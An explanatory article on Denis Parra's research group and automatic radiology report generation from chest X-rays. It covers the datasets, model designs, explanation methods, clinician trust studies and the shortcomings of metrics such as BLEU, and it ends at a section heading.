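# Denis Parra on explainability in automatic medical report generation from images

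## What is automatic report generation, and what has Denis Parra's group done on it?

Automatic report generation is the use of a computer to write the report of an imaging exam, such as a chest X-ray, directly from the images. In a hospital, a radiologist writes that report, and the doctor who ordered the exam acts on it. Computer scientists try to automate this with neural networks, programs that learn from many thousands of images and the reports radiologists wrote for them. Because mistakes can harm patients, researchers also want these systems to have explainability, the ability to justify an outcome in terms a human understands.

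Denis Parra is an associate professor of computer science at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, where he leads the HAIVis (Human-centered AI and Visualization) group. He also holds posts at three Chilean institutes that fund much of this work: iHEALTH, which applies engineering to healthcare; CENIA, the national artificial intelligence centre; and IMFD, which studies the foundations of data. His closest collaborators on report generation are the computer scientists Pablo Messina, Pablo Pino and Álvaro Soto. On the medical side, he works with the radiologist Cecilia Besa and, on some papers, with Sergio Uribe and Marcelo Andía from her department. Parra was interested in explanation before he turned to X-rays. HAIVis' *Publications* lists studies from 2019 and 2020, co-written by Messina, on how to explain to people why a system recommended a particular artwork.

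In the group's 2020 literature review, *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation*, Messina, Pino and colleagues argued that researchers seldom studied how these systems explain their output, and that the scores used to evaluate the reports miss medical errors.

### Why automate the report

Messina and colleagues give a shortage of specialists as the motive for automatic report generation. They write that the demand for reading and reporting images in the United States far exceeds what its physicians can supply, and that the shortage is worse in poorer countries. In *Aprendizaje profundo para generación de reportes radiológicos*, a talk to a Chilean master's programme, Parra (2023) cited Eric Topol's book *Deep Medicine* for the figure of 800 million scans a year in the United States by 2016, or about 60 billion images. Huang (2026) cites the Royal College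 of Radiologists for a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in Britain, projected to reach 40% by 2028.

Parra presents the technology as a way to help radiologists, not replace them. Explanation therefore matters in practice, because if radiologists have to read the whole X-ray afresh to check a draft, the draft saves them only the work of typing.

### What a report contains

The survey includes an example report on two X-rays of one man, a frontal and a lateral view. The report has four parts. The indication gives the reason for the exam, here chest pain, and the comparison refers to earlier chest radiographs. The findings describe what the radiologist sees in the images. Here, the outline of the heart and its neighbouring structures is normal, the lungs show no patch of disease, no fluid around them and no leaked air, and the bones show nothing acute. The one abnormality reported is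 a "stable calcified granuloma" in the upper right lung, a small, hardened nodule left by an old inflammation. The impression, which is the radiologist's conclusion, is "No acute cardiopulmonary process."

This short report shows why the task is harder than captioning a photograph. Most of the findings are that something is absent, so a system has to get absences right as well as presences. The impression leaves out the granuloma because an old nodule does not explain the man's chest pain, and that omission takes clinical judgement, not just summarizing. The word "stable" depends on the earlier X-rays, so a system that receives only today's images can only guess at it. Yet 32 of the 40 systems that Messina and colleagues reviewed took a single image as input. Six also took some text, such as the indication. None of the papers dealt with how a condition changes from one exam to the next.

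### The encoder-decoder of 2020

Most systems of the time used an encoder-decoder design, borrowed from programs that caption everyday pictures. One network turns the image into numbers, and a second turns those numbers into text.

The encoder is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the image in successive layers. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes. The network outputs a grid of W × H positions, each with C numbers that describe one patch of the X-ray. Averaging over the grid gives a single list of numbers, a vector, for the whole image.

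The decoder is usually a recurrent neural network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a state from each word to the next. Starting from the image vector, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and outputs one. It then uses that word as input for the next step, and continues until it produces a stop signal. Parra illustrated this with the Spanish words "La silueta" ("the silhouette"), which in a radiology report should be likely to be followed by "cardiaca" ("cardiac") and very unlikely to be followed by "felina" ("feline").

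Many decoders add an attention mechanism. Before each word or sentence, it assigns every position in the grid a weight, with all weights summing to one, and gives the decoder the weighted average of the patches. Colouring the X-ray by these weights produces a heatmap, and many of the field's explanations are heatmaps of this kind.

LSTMs perform poorly on long texts, so seven of the reviewed papers use two of them. A sentence-level LSTM produces a topic vector for each sentence, and a word-level LSTM generates the sentence from that vector. Three more papers extended this design by training separate word-level networks for normal and abnormal sentences, because healthy findings are far more common in the data and a single network tends to learn the normal phrases too well and the abnormal ones too poorly.

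Training, in 32 of the 40 papers, used a method called teacher forcing. The model receives the image and the radiologist's words up to some point, and has to predict the radiologist's next word. Writing wₜ for the word at position t, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image),

which pushes up the probability of whatever the radiologist in fact wrote. Nothing in this sum refers to medicine. The "no" in "no pleural effusion" counts as one word, exactly as an "of" or a "the" does, though losing it reverses the diagnosis. Messina and colleagues accordingly call the method suboptimal for medicine. Five papers tried reinforcement learning instead, which lets a designer reward the finished report for any quality that a score can capture, but only one of the five rewarded medical correctness.

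### Templates and vision-language models

In a template system, people write the sentences in advance, a classifier identifies the conditions in the image, and simple rules pick the matching sentences, so the system doesn't need a word-by-word decoder. Five of the reviewed papers used this approach, and three others combined templates with free generation. One of those hybrids, HRGR, could use a template or generate new text for each sentence. It used a template about 80% of the time, which suggests that radiology reports are repetitive.

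Parra's group used templates to generate reports in *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-Rays Using Templates* (Pino, Parra Santander and colleagues, 2021). *Inteligencia artificial para escribir reportes médicos*, an illustrated explainer for lay readers from Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, describes 26 template sentences covering 13 abnormalities. Each abnormality has one sentence for when it is present and one for when it is absent, such as "The heart is enlarged" and "The heart size is normal." The method is rigid because each new abnormality needs new sentences.

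By 2026 researchers mostly start from a vision-language model, in which a connector joins an image encoder to a large language model. *iHealth-Chile-1 at RRG24* (Campanini, Loch and colleagues) describes the group's own 2024 system, which has this design. Such models follow written instructions, so one system can write a whole report, describe a single region of the chest, or mark where that region is. They still make things up. In an example from *CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026), MAIRA-2, a leading model, finds the left collarbone in an X-ray and then reports a fracture that is not there.

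### The data

All of these systems learn from collections that pair images with reports, and two matter most here. IU X-ray (IU stands for Indiana University) dates from 2015 and holds 7,470 frontal and lateral chest X-rays with 3,955 reports. Annotators tagged each report by hand with standard medical terms. It was the field's common benchmark in 2020, used in 22 of the 40 reviewed papers, but it is tiny by deep learning standards. It also has no standard split into training and test cases, so each team made its own, and a higher score in one paper may only reflect an easier test set.

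MIMIC-CXR, from 2019, is some fifty times larger, with 377,110 images and 227,827 reports (*CheXpert Plus* (2024) gives 227,835 studies). Only one of the papers reviewed in the survey had used it. Its makers tagged the reports with the CheXpert labeler, a rule-based tool that marks 14 labels (13 abnormalities and "no finding") as present, absent or uncertain. All the exams come from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, so a model trained on them also learns that hospital's patient mix and phrasing. More recent collections cover more sites. For example, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) released ReXGradient-160K, with 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 medical sites, all in the United States.

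### How the survey was made, and how it has aged

The group posted the survey as a preprint in October 2020, and the journal version, Messina, Pino and colleagues (2022), appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Its ten authors include computer scientists and radiology researchers. They ran two main queries on seven search engines, including Google Scholar, PubMed and Scopus, and kept 45 papers in which a deep learning system produced at least one sentence of natural language from medical images of humans. After reading these in full, they discarded five that either proposed no method of their own or addressed a different task, and reviewed the remaining 40.

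Messina and colleagues read 40 papers to answer six questions: what datasets researchers use, which deep learning methods, which explanation techniques, which measures of quality, how well the systems perform, and what remains unsolved. Of the 40 papers, 24 dealt with chest X-rays, and the rest covered mammograms, ultrasound, biopsies, retinal photographs and other images. Messina and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to imaging other than chest X-rays, where radiologists look for different things.

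The survey is now out of date as a guide to model design. All 40 systems used convolutional networks for the image, and only one generated its text with a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Transformers caught on faster for text than for images. In 2023 Parra told his audience that convolutional networks still competed with Transformers in vision, while in language Transformers had largely beaten recurrent networks. The survey's criticisms of explanation and evaluation are more likely to last, because they concern what researchers chose to measure and would apply to any architecture.

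### The Spanish-language dataset

Nearly all of the public reports are in English, so a system trained on them is of limited use in a Chilean hospital. In 2023 Parra and Besa began a project to change that, with a grant from Chile's national research agency, ANID. ANID's *Multimodal, multitask and transfer learning for deep radiological report generation* (2023) gives the project's term as 2023 to 2026 and lists the public release of a large set of chest X-rays with Spanish reports among its aims. According to HAIVis' *Multimodal, multitask and transfer learning for Deep radiological report generation*, the researchers plan to collect and annotate the reports with clinical experts, and then adapt models trained in English so that they need little additional Spanish data.

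The dataset does not appear to have been released. The HAIVis project page lists it only as an expected result, and neither the group's publication list nor Parra's news posts about his work, which run to June 2026, mention a paper on it.

The gap is also somewhat smaller than the project's description suggests. PadChest, a public collection from a hospital in Alicante, has offered 109,931 Spanish reports since 2019, but none of the 40 papers in the survey had used it. So part of the problem in 2020 was that researchers weren't using the Spanish data that already existed. A second collection would still be useful, particularly one from outside Spain, because hospitals write reports differently even in the same language.

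### The group's works by date

HAIVis and Parra list the following works on medical reports and on explanation in medicine, among others.

- 2020: the survey preprint, and a workshop paper on the performance of existing report generators and the metrics researchers use to score them.
- 2021: the template system of Pino and colleagues. A team from the university also won the caption prediction task at ImageCLEF, an international competition.
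- 2022: the journal version of the survey, and a two-stage report generator for chest X-rays.
- 2023: the start of the Spanish-language project, and a proposed framework for evaluating explainable AI with its human users.
- 2024: a method for extracting factual statements from radiology reports, and two papers for a shared task on report generation. One was the vision-language system of Campanini and colleagues. The other, by Loch, Messina and colleagues, in *iHealth-Chile-3&2 at RRG24*, went back to templates and placed seventh.
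- 2025: a report generator for mammograms by Godoy, Mellado and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Framework for Automated Generation of Mammography Radiology Reports*, and a systematic review of how researchers test explainable AI in healthcare with users.
- June 2026: *CURE*, a collaboration with KAUST in Saudi Arabia, at the computer vision conference CVPR.

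## How well do these systems explain their reports, and does that earn a radiologist's trust?

Messina and colleagues want these systems to explain their reports because mistakes can harm patients and because diagnosis involves judgement, so competent readers can disagree about the same X-ray. They argue that doctors would wonder whether to trust even a perfectly accurate system, since one reason to prefer a radiologist is the chance to understand the reasoning behind the findings. They want explanations to win clinicians' trust and to help clinicians judge the quality of the output. These aims can conflict, because a persuasive explanation can lead a doctor to trust a wrong report.

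By 2020, researchers had done little to make these systems explain their reports. Only two of the 40 papers focused on explanation. In 29 papers, the system also produced an output, such as a heatmap, that could serve as a local explanation (an explanation of one report, not of the whole system). Most of those papers did not present it as an explanation, and hardly any tested it as one.

### What the explanations consist of

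The simplest explanation is a list of labels. Many systems classify the image as a step in writing the report, and a radiologist who sees the label "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) can compare it with both the X-ray and the sentence in the report. Specific labels help more than broad ones, and some systems named only the organ or the type of image. The decoder can also write text that contradicts the labels, unless fixed rules turn them into sentences, as in a template system.

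Attention weights are one of several sources of heatmaps. The reviewed systems used them to produce one heatmap per word, per sentence or per report. Such a map shows which image regions the decoder drew on but not how it used them, so a bright patch at the base of the left lung is equally compatible with "effusion" and "no effusion".

Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works backwards from a classification. It starts from the network's score y for one label, say pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung), and from the encoder's W × H grid. Writing Aₖ(i, j) for the k-th number at position (i, j), it measures how strongly the score responds to that number, averaged over the grid:

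αₖ = (1/WH) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then colours each position by the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

A Grad-CAM map is tied to one label, which makes it more specific than an attention map, but it is coarse. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a network with a 7 × 7 grid, so each position covers a seventh of the image's width, far more than a small nodule. If a separate decoder writes the report, Grad-CAM explains the label but not the sentence. In *Medical Imaging Reports*, the slides of a talk on AI in imaging, Parra (2023) calls such methods useful but susceptible to adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an image that mislead a network.

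A few systems segment the image instead, assigning every pixel to a class such as liver or tumour. Researchers can score the outlines against an expert's, but an outline shows only where the system located the tumour, not why the system described it as it did. One system that read the doctor's indication along with the X-ray could also produce a text heatmap, showing which words of the indication most influenced each word of the report. The heatmap might reveal that a phrase came from the indication rather than the image.

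A counterfactual shows how the X-ray would look if the diagnosis were different. Spinks and Moens (2019), in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, built a system that does this for enlarged hearts. It turns an X-ray x into a vector r, from which one network writes a diagnosis and a caption, and another, the generator G, draws an X-ray. To explain a diagnosis, the system searches near r for a vector r′ that minimises

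−log p(d′ | r′) + ‖G(r′) − x‖² + ‖r′ − r‖²,

where d′ is the nearest alternative diagnosis. The first term favours vectors that yield the alternative diagnosis, and the other two keep the new picture and the new vector close to the originals. The doctor can then compare the two X-rays and see, for instance, a slightly wider heart. But the drawing shows what the generator learned about enlarged hearts. It matches what the diagnosing network responded to only as far as training made the two networks mirror each other.

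Messina and colleagues found no paper that presented the system's uncertainty as an explanation, and none with a global explanation. Spinks and Moens came close to presenting uncertainty, because the first word their decoder produces is the diagnosis, and the probabilities for that word give an estimate such as 70% enlarged heart, 30% normal. The lack of global explanations matters more for daily work, because a radiologist who knows that a system tends to miss small nodules knows to check for them, whatever any single heatmap shows.

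### Two studies with doctors

The two papers that focused on explanation were also the only ones that asked experts to rate it. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), Gale, Carneiro and colleagues froze a trained hip-fracture classifier and trained a second network to describe each fracture in a standard sentence with a vocabulary of 26 words. Five doctors, each with three to seven years' clinical experience, rated explanations for 30 images on a scale of 1 to 10, imagining that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. Heatmaps averaged 4.4, sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8.

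The doctors clearly preferred written explanations to visual ones. However, all 30 images showed real fractures, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis. The sentences also came from a network trained on a radiologist's descriptions of fractures, and nothing in that training made them reflect the classifier's reasons. Applying the result to report generation raises a further problem, because the study used generated text as the explanation, whereas in report generation the text itself needs explaining.

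Spinks and Moens compared their counterfactuals with heatmaps. Three clinicians judged 150 chest X-rays for each method on a scale from 1 to 4. The counterfactuals scored 2.39 and the heatmaps 1.31 on whether the evidence helped explain the diagnosis, and 2.45 and 1.81 on whether the network seemed to understand which parts of the image mattered. The gap is large, but both counterfactual scores are just below 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. The heatmaps came from a different network, and the only possible diagnoses were a normal X-ray and an enlarged heart, a condition whose counterfactual is unusually easy to read. The better-rated explanations also didn't change what the clinicians concluded. They agreed with the diagnosis 88% of the time with counterfactuals and 89% with heatmaps, and were equally certain of their own diagnosis with both methods.

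### Three tests of an explanation

Messina and colleagues propose three tests, adapted from earlier work on what clinicians want: consistency, agreement with domain knowledge, and effect on the user.

Consistency tests check how an explanation changes when the image, the prediction or the model changes. They cite a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled the learned weights of image classifiers and checked whether the heatmaps changed too. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but some other methods produced nearly the same map from the scrambled network. Those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned, however convincing they looked.

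An explanation agrees with domain knowledge when it matches what an expert would point to. Researchers usually measure this agreement by comparing heatmaps with regions that radiologists have marked. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* on a 2022 comparison of seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common chest conditions, in which every method did worse than the radiologists.

Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *XBENCH*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 12,601 cases and 36 findings. Their seven models match images with phrases rather than write reports, but report generators often contain image encoders trained this way. On one measure, a model passes if the hottest point of its map falls inside the radiologist's region. On one dataset, the best model passed in 62% of cases on average, with 99% for enlarged hearts and 24% for nodules. The heart result is less impressive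 than it looks because the heart is large and always in about the same place, so a map that lit up the same spot every time would also do well.

Models that recognised disease better also produced more accurate heatmaps overall. For small findings, though, Luo and colleagues found that models could recognise a condition well while their heatmaps highlighted the wrong place. They attribute this to the models relying on the overall look of the image, but the models may have used the right patch and the heatmaps failed to show it. Comparing heatmaps with a radiologist's marks cannot distinguish these explanations, so a system also has to pass the consistency test.

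The effect on the user is the hardest to assess. Messina and colleagues ask whether the explanation is useful, justifies the decision and takes a form that suits the expert, and they give the ratings by Gale's doctors as an example. Ratings, though, measure what people like. Later experiments measured how explanations affect people's decisions, and the results differ.

### From explanation to trust

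*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians and medical students agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Explanations also tend to raise trust, according to many studies in the 2025 review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*. But trust is useful only when it matches the system's accuracy. Otherwise, radiologists miss the errors of a poor system or lose the help of a good one.

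Kayser and colleagues tested whether explanations improve that match. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, each shown with an AI suggestion, such as "pneumonia", that was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the suggestions came alone, and the rest came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation or both. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but a single classifier made all the suggestions.

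Participants liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least, ranking heatmaps below no explanation at all. Over all the images, however, no type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2% less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3% less accurate than those with both. The worst case was a wrong diagnosis with a mostly correct description of the image, which made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were with no explanation.

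Explanations helped when they were sound and the suggested diagnosis was right, or when they were visibly poor and the diagnosis was wrong. In those cases, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3% over no explanation. Explanations therefore need to look poor when the diagnosis is wrong, but fluent text seldom does. This is a particular worry for report generators, whose whole output is fluent text.

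The format of the explanation also matters. Wagner and Schlippe found that a box drawn around the disease, shown with a written report, beat every other format on understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Heatmaps alone scored lower than having no explanation on understandability and speed. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false, and across all formats half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Half of the AI diagnoses in the study were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and only about one participant in eight specialised in radiology.

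Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even specialists. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment measured the influence of suggestions given without explanations, which any explanation has to counteract.

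A wrong AI estimate can lead to a wrong management decision even when the reader has interpreted the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees in breast imaging, participants who had put a case in the right category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. Measuring only whether they read the image correctly would not have revealed these errors.

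The 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence. Relevant explanations and signals of the AI's confidence helped. Three of those 11 studies also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

### Should validation come first?

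In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify a decision about a single patient. Instead of explanations, they would rather have rigorous validation, meaning tests of a system's accuracy on many patients, including those of other hospitals. Oakden-Rayner had co-authored the hip fracture study.

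Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) made a related objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They argue that most explanations of this kind are rationalisations that a second method produces after an opaque network has made the decision. They call what the doctor gains "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

In their survey, Messina and colleagues put medical correctness first among the things to measure, and they never offered explanation as a substitute for validation. But validation yields an average. If a system gets 95% of its reports right, a radiologist reading one draft still does not know whether that draft is among the other 5%, or which of its sentences is wrong. An explanation can help even if it does not reflect what the network responded to, because a box around an alleged fracture lets the radiologist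 look at the bone and decide.

This reply defends only explanations that a radiologist can check against the image, which excludes a vague highlight over half a lung. It also covers only part of a report, because a box cannot mark a fracture that is not there. To confirm "no acute bone abnormality", the radiologist still has to look at all the bones. The critics have the better argument about absent findings, because the radiologist's main reason to rely on such a sentence is the system's record of not missing abnormalities.

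### Working with a draft

If report generation is to make radiologists "more efficient and effective", as Parra puts it, an explanation has to be worth the time it takes to read. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants spent 36.0 seconds on an image with no explanation and 43.1 seconds, about a fifth longer, on one with both text and a heatmap. Checking a full draft report is a different task, but explanations will add time there too.

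Messina and colleagues also ask for systems that doctors can interact with, not just a display beside the text. A radiologist who spots an error should be able to correct it easily, but only one of the 40 systems, CLARA, was designed for shared writing, completing a sentence after a person types a few words. Clinicians may want to ask about one detail instead of reading a full report, get a measurement, or learn how a condition has changed since the last exam. A doctor who doubts a sentence about the left lung could also check it by asking what the system finds there, although a second fluent answer may repeat the mistake.

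In its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company Harrison.ai says that raters found its earlier model's drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for reports by radiologists. About a fifth of the ratings went against the radiologists' own reports, which supports the survey's premise that this work is open to judgement. About a third went against the AI drafts, which gives a rough idea of how often radiologists would need to intervene, but the ratings don't measure whether a busy radiologist would catch the bad drafts.

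Finding that out takes prospective studies, which follow radiologists as they use drafts on new patients. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* calls for prospective validation. It also recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Besides asking for their opinions, it recommends measuring how many errors they catch, how often they rightly reject the AI's advice and how much time they spend.

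## How can one tell whether a generated report is medically correct?

To count the errors in a draft report, one must first define an error. The surest way to check a report is to have a radiologist read it, but Messina and colleagues note that developers cannot ask radiologists to read hundreds of reports after every small change to a model. Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics, most of which compare the generated report with a reference report that a radiologist wrote for the same exam.

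### Counting shared words

Text-overlap metrics come from translation, summarizing and captioning. BLEU, the most common, measures what share of the generated words, word pairs and longer sequences also occur in the reference. If pₙ is the share for sequences of n words,

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

where b is 1 unless the generated text is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

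The survey gives an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose the radiologist wrote "effusion is observed", meaning there is fluid around the lung, and the system wrote "effusion is not observed". Three of the system's four words and one of its three word pairs match, so BLEU-2 is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5 for a sentence that means the opposite. "There is pleural fluid" would be correct but score 0, because it shares only the word "is" with the reference.

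ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then calculates precision (the share of the generated text that matches), recall (the share of the reference that the generated text covers) and their harmonic mean, F1. The false sentence contains every word of the reference in order, so its recall is 1, its precision is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.86.

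CIDEr-D, which ranges from 0 to 10, gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the reports, so "granuloma" counts more than "the". The word "no" can reverse a diagnosis, but it gets little weight by itself because it appears in most radiology reports.

In their 2021 paper on templates, Pino and colleagues scored three short reports against the reference "Heart size is mildly enlarged. Small right pneumothorax is seen." The last column compares each report's medical labels with those of the reference, using the CheXpert labeler.

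| Generated report | Correct statements | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax is seen. | 0 of 2 | 0.493 | 0.715 | 0 |
| The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. No pneumothorax. | 1 of 2 | 0.146 | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax on right lung. | 2 of 2 | 0.075 | 0.289 | 1 |

BLEU ranks the reports in exactly the wrong order. But three invented reports show only that this can happen, not that it happens often enough to distort research.

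### One healthy report for every patient

In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) tested how well a system could score on IU X-ray without any medical skill. They built five weak baselines. The first gave every patient the same report, made of common sentences about healthy chests. The second picked a random training report, and the third copied the report of the most similar training image. The other two output the training set's most common sentences or words in random order. Pino and colleagues compared these baselines with four published models (KERP, TieNet, one by Xue and Huang, and one by Liu and colleagues) and two ordinary encoder-decoders that they trained themselves. BLEU here is the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4.

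| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Huang | 0.310 | 0.380 | – | – | – |
| KERP | 0.298 | 0.339 | 0.280 | – | – |
| Same healthy report for all | 0.289 | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.225 | 0.359 | 1.490 | 0.916 | – |
| Group's encoder-decoder | 0.225 | 0.338 | 0.284 | 0.912 | 0.505 |
| Most similar image | 0.211 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.903 | 0.518 |
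| TieNet | 0.182 | 0.311 | 1.335 | 0.902 | – |

The fixed report came close to the two leading models on BLEU and beat the other two. The 50 most common words in random order scored 0.375 on BLEU-1, compared with 0.369 for the model by Liu and colleagues. CIDEr-D separated two of the published models from the baselines, but those two were no more accurate than the fixed report.

That accuracy of 0.915 is high only because disease is rare in the data. About 76% of the sentences in IU X-ray describe no abnormality, so a report that never mentions disease is right about most labels for most patients. AUC corrects for this. For a yes-or-no label, it averages the share of sick patients whom the report marks as sick and the share of healthy patients whom it marks as healthy. The fixed report gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so its AUC is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as random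 guessing.

Pino and colleagues copied the published models' scores from papers that used different test sets, which weakens the comparison. Those papers also gave no AUC, so the published models may have been clinically accurate in ways that BLEU did not measure. The group's own encoder-decoders allow a fairer comparison. Their BLEU scores were similar to those of published models, but their AUCs of 0.505 and 0.508 show that they had learned almost nothing about disease.

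In 2021 the group tested the fixed report on the much larger MIMIC-CXR. It scored a BLEU of 0.137, well below the best published score of 0.257 but above two trained models that the group ran itself (0.103 and 0.120). On IU X-ray, the group also raised its template system's BLEU from 0.167 to 0.273 just by phrasing the same medical content in more common sentences.

### What researchers were checking in 2020

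In the survey, 29 of the 40 papers used only text-overlap metrics to test the reports automatically. Many papers also measured how well an intermediate classifier recognised disease, but Messina and colleagues point out that this does not test the report itself.

Only four papers had experts judge correctness. A radiologist found that the hip-fracture system of Gale and colleagues described the character of the fracture correctly in 98% of cases and its location in 90%. A medical expert gave 30 reports on liver scans an average rating of 2.33 on a scale from 1 (definite accept) to 5 (definite reject). A medical professional scored captions for ultrasound images from 0 to 2 on four qualities, and the averages were between 0.5 and 1. Clinicians mostly agreed with the diagnoses made by Spinks and Moens's system. Messina and colleagues prefer the fracture and ultrasound studies because developers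 can use the separate scores to see what to fix, which they can't do with the liver study's single rating.

The survey calls for a standard protocol in which experienced radiologists, preferably several, evaluate the reports. Measuring how much they agree also matters, since a system may score badly on an X-ray because the image itself is ambiguous.

### Labels and graphs

Ten of the papers introduced an automatic metric for medical correctness. The simplest compared medical keywords in the generated and reference reports. Others used the CheXpert labeler, whose rules account for negation, so it marks effusion as present in "effusion is observed" and absent in "effusion is not observed". Researchers run it on both reports and calculate precision, recall and F1 from the two sets of labels.

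The labels do not include an abnormality's size or position. If the third report in the example above had put the pneumothorax in the left lung, its CheXpert F1 would still be 1, although a doctor who acted on it might treat the wrong side.

MIRQI (Medical Image Report Quality Index) identifies 20 abnormalities and uses a grammatical parser to find each one's attributes, such as severity, size or location. It then builds a graph for each report, in which each abnormality is a node with its attributes and nodes that belong to the same organ are linked, and matches the two reports' graphs node by node. Messina and colleagues thought it the most promising metric because it captures these attributes and relations, but said they could not tell whether it was good enough because its creators had not compared it with expert judgement. No one had done so for the other correctness metrics in the survey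 either.

The group's own 2021 results give a reason to doubt MIRQI. On IU X-ray, Pino and colleagues measured a MIRQI F1 of 0.469 for the fixed healthy report and 0.484 for a trained encoder-decoder, a very small difference. CheXpert F1 separated them more clearly, at 0.038 and 0.140. MIRQI worked much better on MIMIC-CXR, where the scores were 0.163 and 0.644. The MIRQI scores were probably close on IU X-ray because so many of its patients are healthy that a healthy report is often correct.

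### Comparing reports fact by fact

In *Extracting and Encoding*, Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024) proposed the group's own metric, CXRFEScore. It compares whatever facts the generated and reference reports contain, without using a fixed list of abnormalities.

First, a language model called the fact extractor splits each sentence into short statements with one observation each. A sentence that rules out heart failure, an infiltrate and a large effusion becomes three facts, each with its own "no". The group chose 94,934 sentences from MIMIC-CXR reports for variety and difficulty, and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 extract the facts from them. They then trained T5-small, a much smaller and cheaper model, to imitate the results.

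Next, an encoder turns each fact into a vector of 128 numbers. The group started from CXR-BERT, an existing language model for chest X-ray reports, and trained it to place facts with similar meanings close together. One training task uses three sentences: an anchor a, a sentence p that is close to it in meaning, and a sentence n that is not. Training minimises

−log σ(sim(a, p) − sim(a, n)),

where sim is the similarity of two vectors and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as p moves closer to a than n is.

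With that task alone, the encoder distinguished agreeing sentences from contradictory ones with only 59.2% accuracy on MS-CXR-T, a test set about changes over time, where guessing gives 50%. Adding two training tasks that used pairs of agreeing or contradictory sentences raised accuracy to 91.7%. GPT-4 generated most of the roughly 169,000 training pairs.

To score a report, the metric compares every fact in the reference R with every fact in the generated report C. Writing Mᵢⱼ for the similarity of reference fact i and generated fact j,

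CXRFEScore = ½ [ (1/|R|) Σᵢ maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ + (1/|C|) Σⱼ maxᵢ Mᵢⱼ ].

The first term falls when the system leaves out a fact, and the second when it invents one. However, all facts count equally, so if a system reproduces nine of ten facts exactly and the closest match for the tenth has a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.965 whether the missing fact is an old scar or a collapsed lung.

The group tested whether the metric gives higher scores to pairs of sentences that agree than to pairs that contradict each other. Its best version reached an AUC of 0.938, against 0.537 for BLEU, 0.582 for CheXpert F1 and 0.610 for RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms in two reports and the relations between them. Judging by the numbers of pairs, about a quarter probably came from the encoder's training data, which would inflate the result. On two separate test sets, the encoder still distinguished agreement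 from contradiction with 94.9% and 86.4% accuracy. The metric was also better than competing metrics at finding reports with similar medical tags in IU X-ray, a dataset the group had not used to develop it.

Radiologists or other doctors had annotated at least part of each test dataset, but none of them judged whether CXRFEScore gave generated reports the right scores. The metric therefore had not met the 2020 survey's standard for other metrics, and Messina and colleagues acknowledge that they need more evaluation by radiologists. Even so, they report it alongside other metrics for CURE, and *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) does the same for its own system.

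### Checking metrics against radiologists

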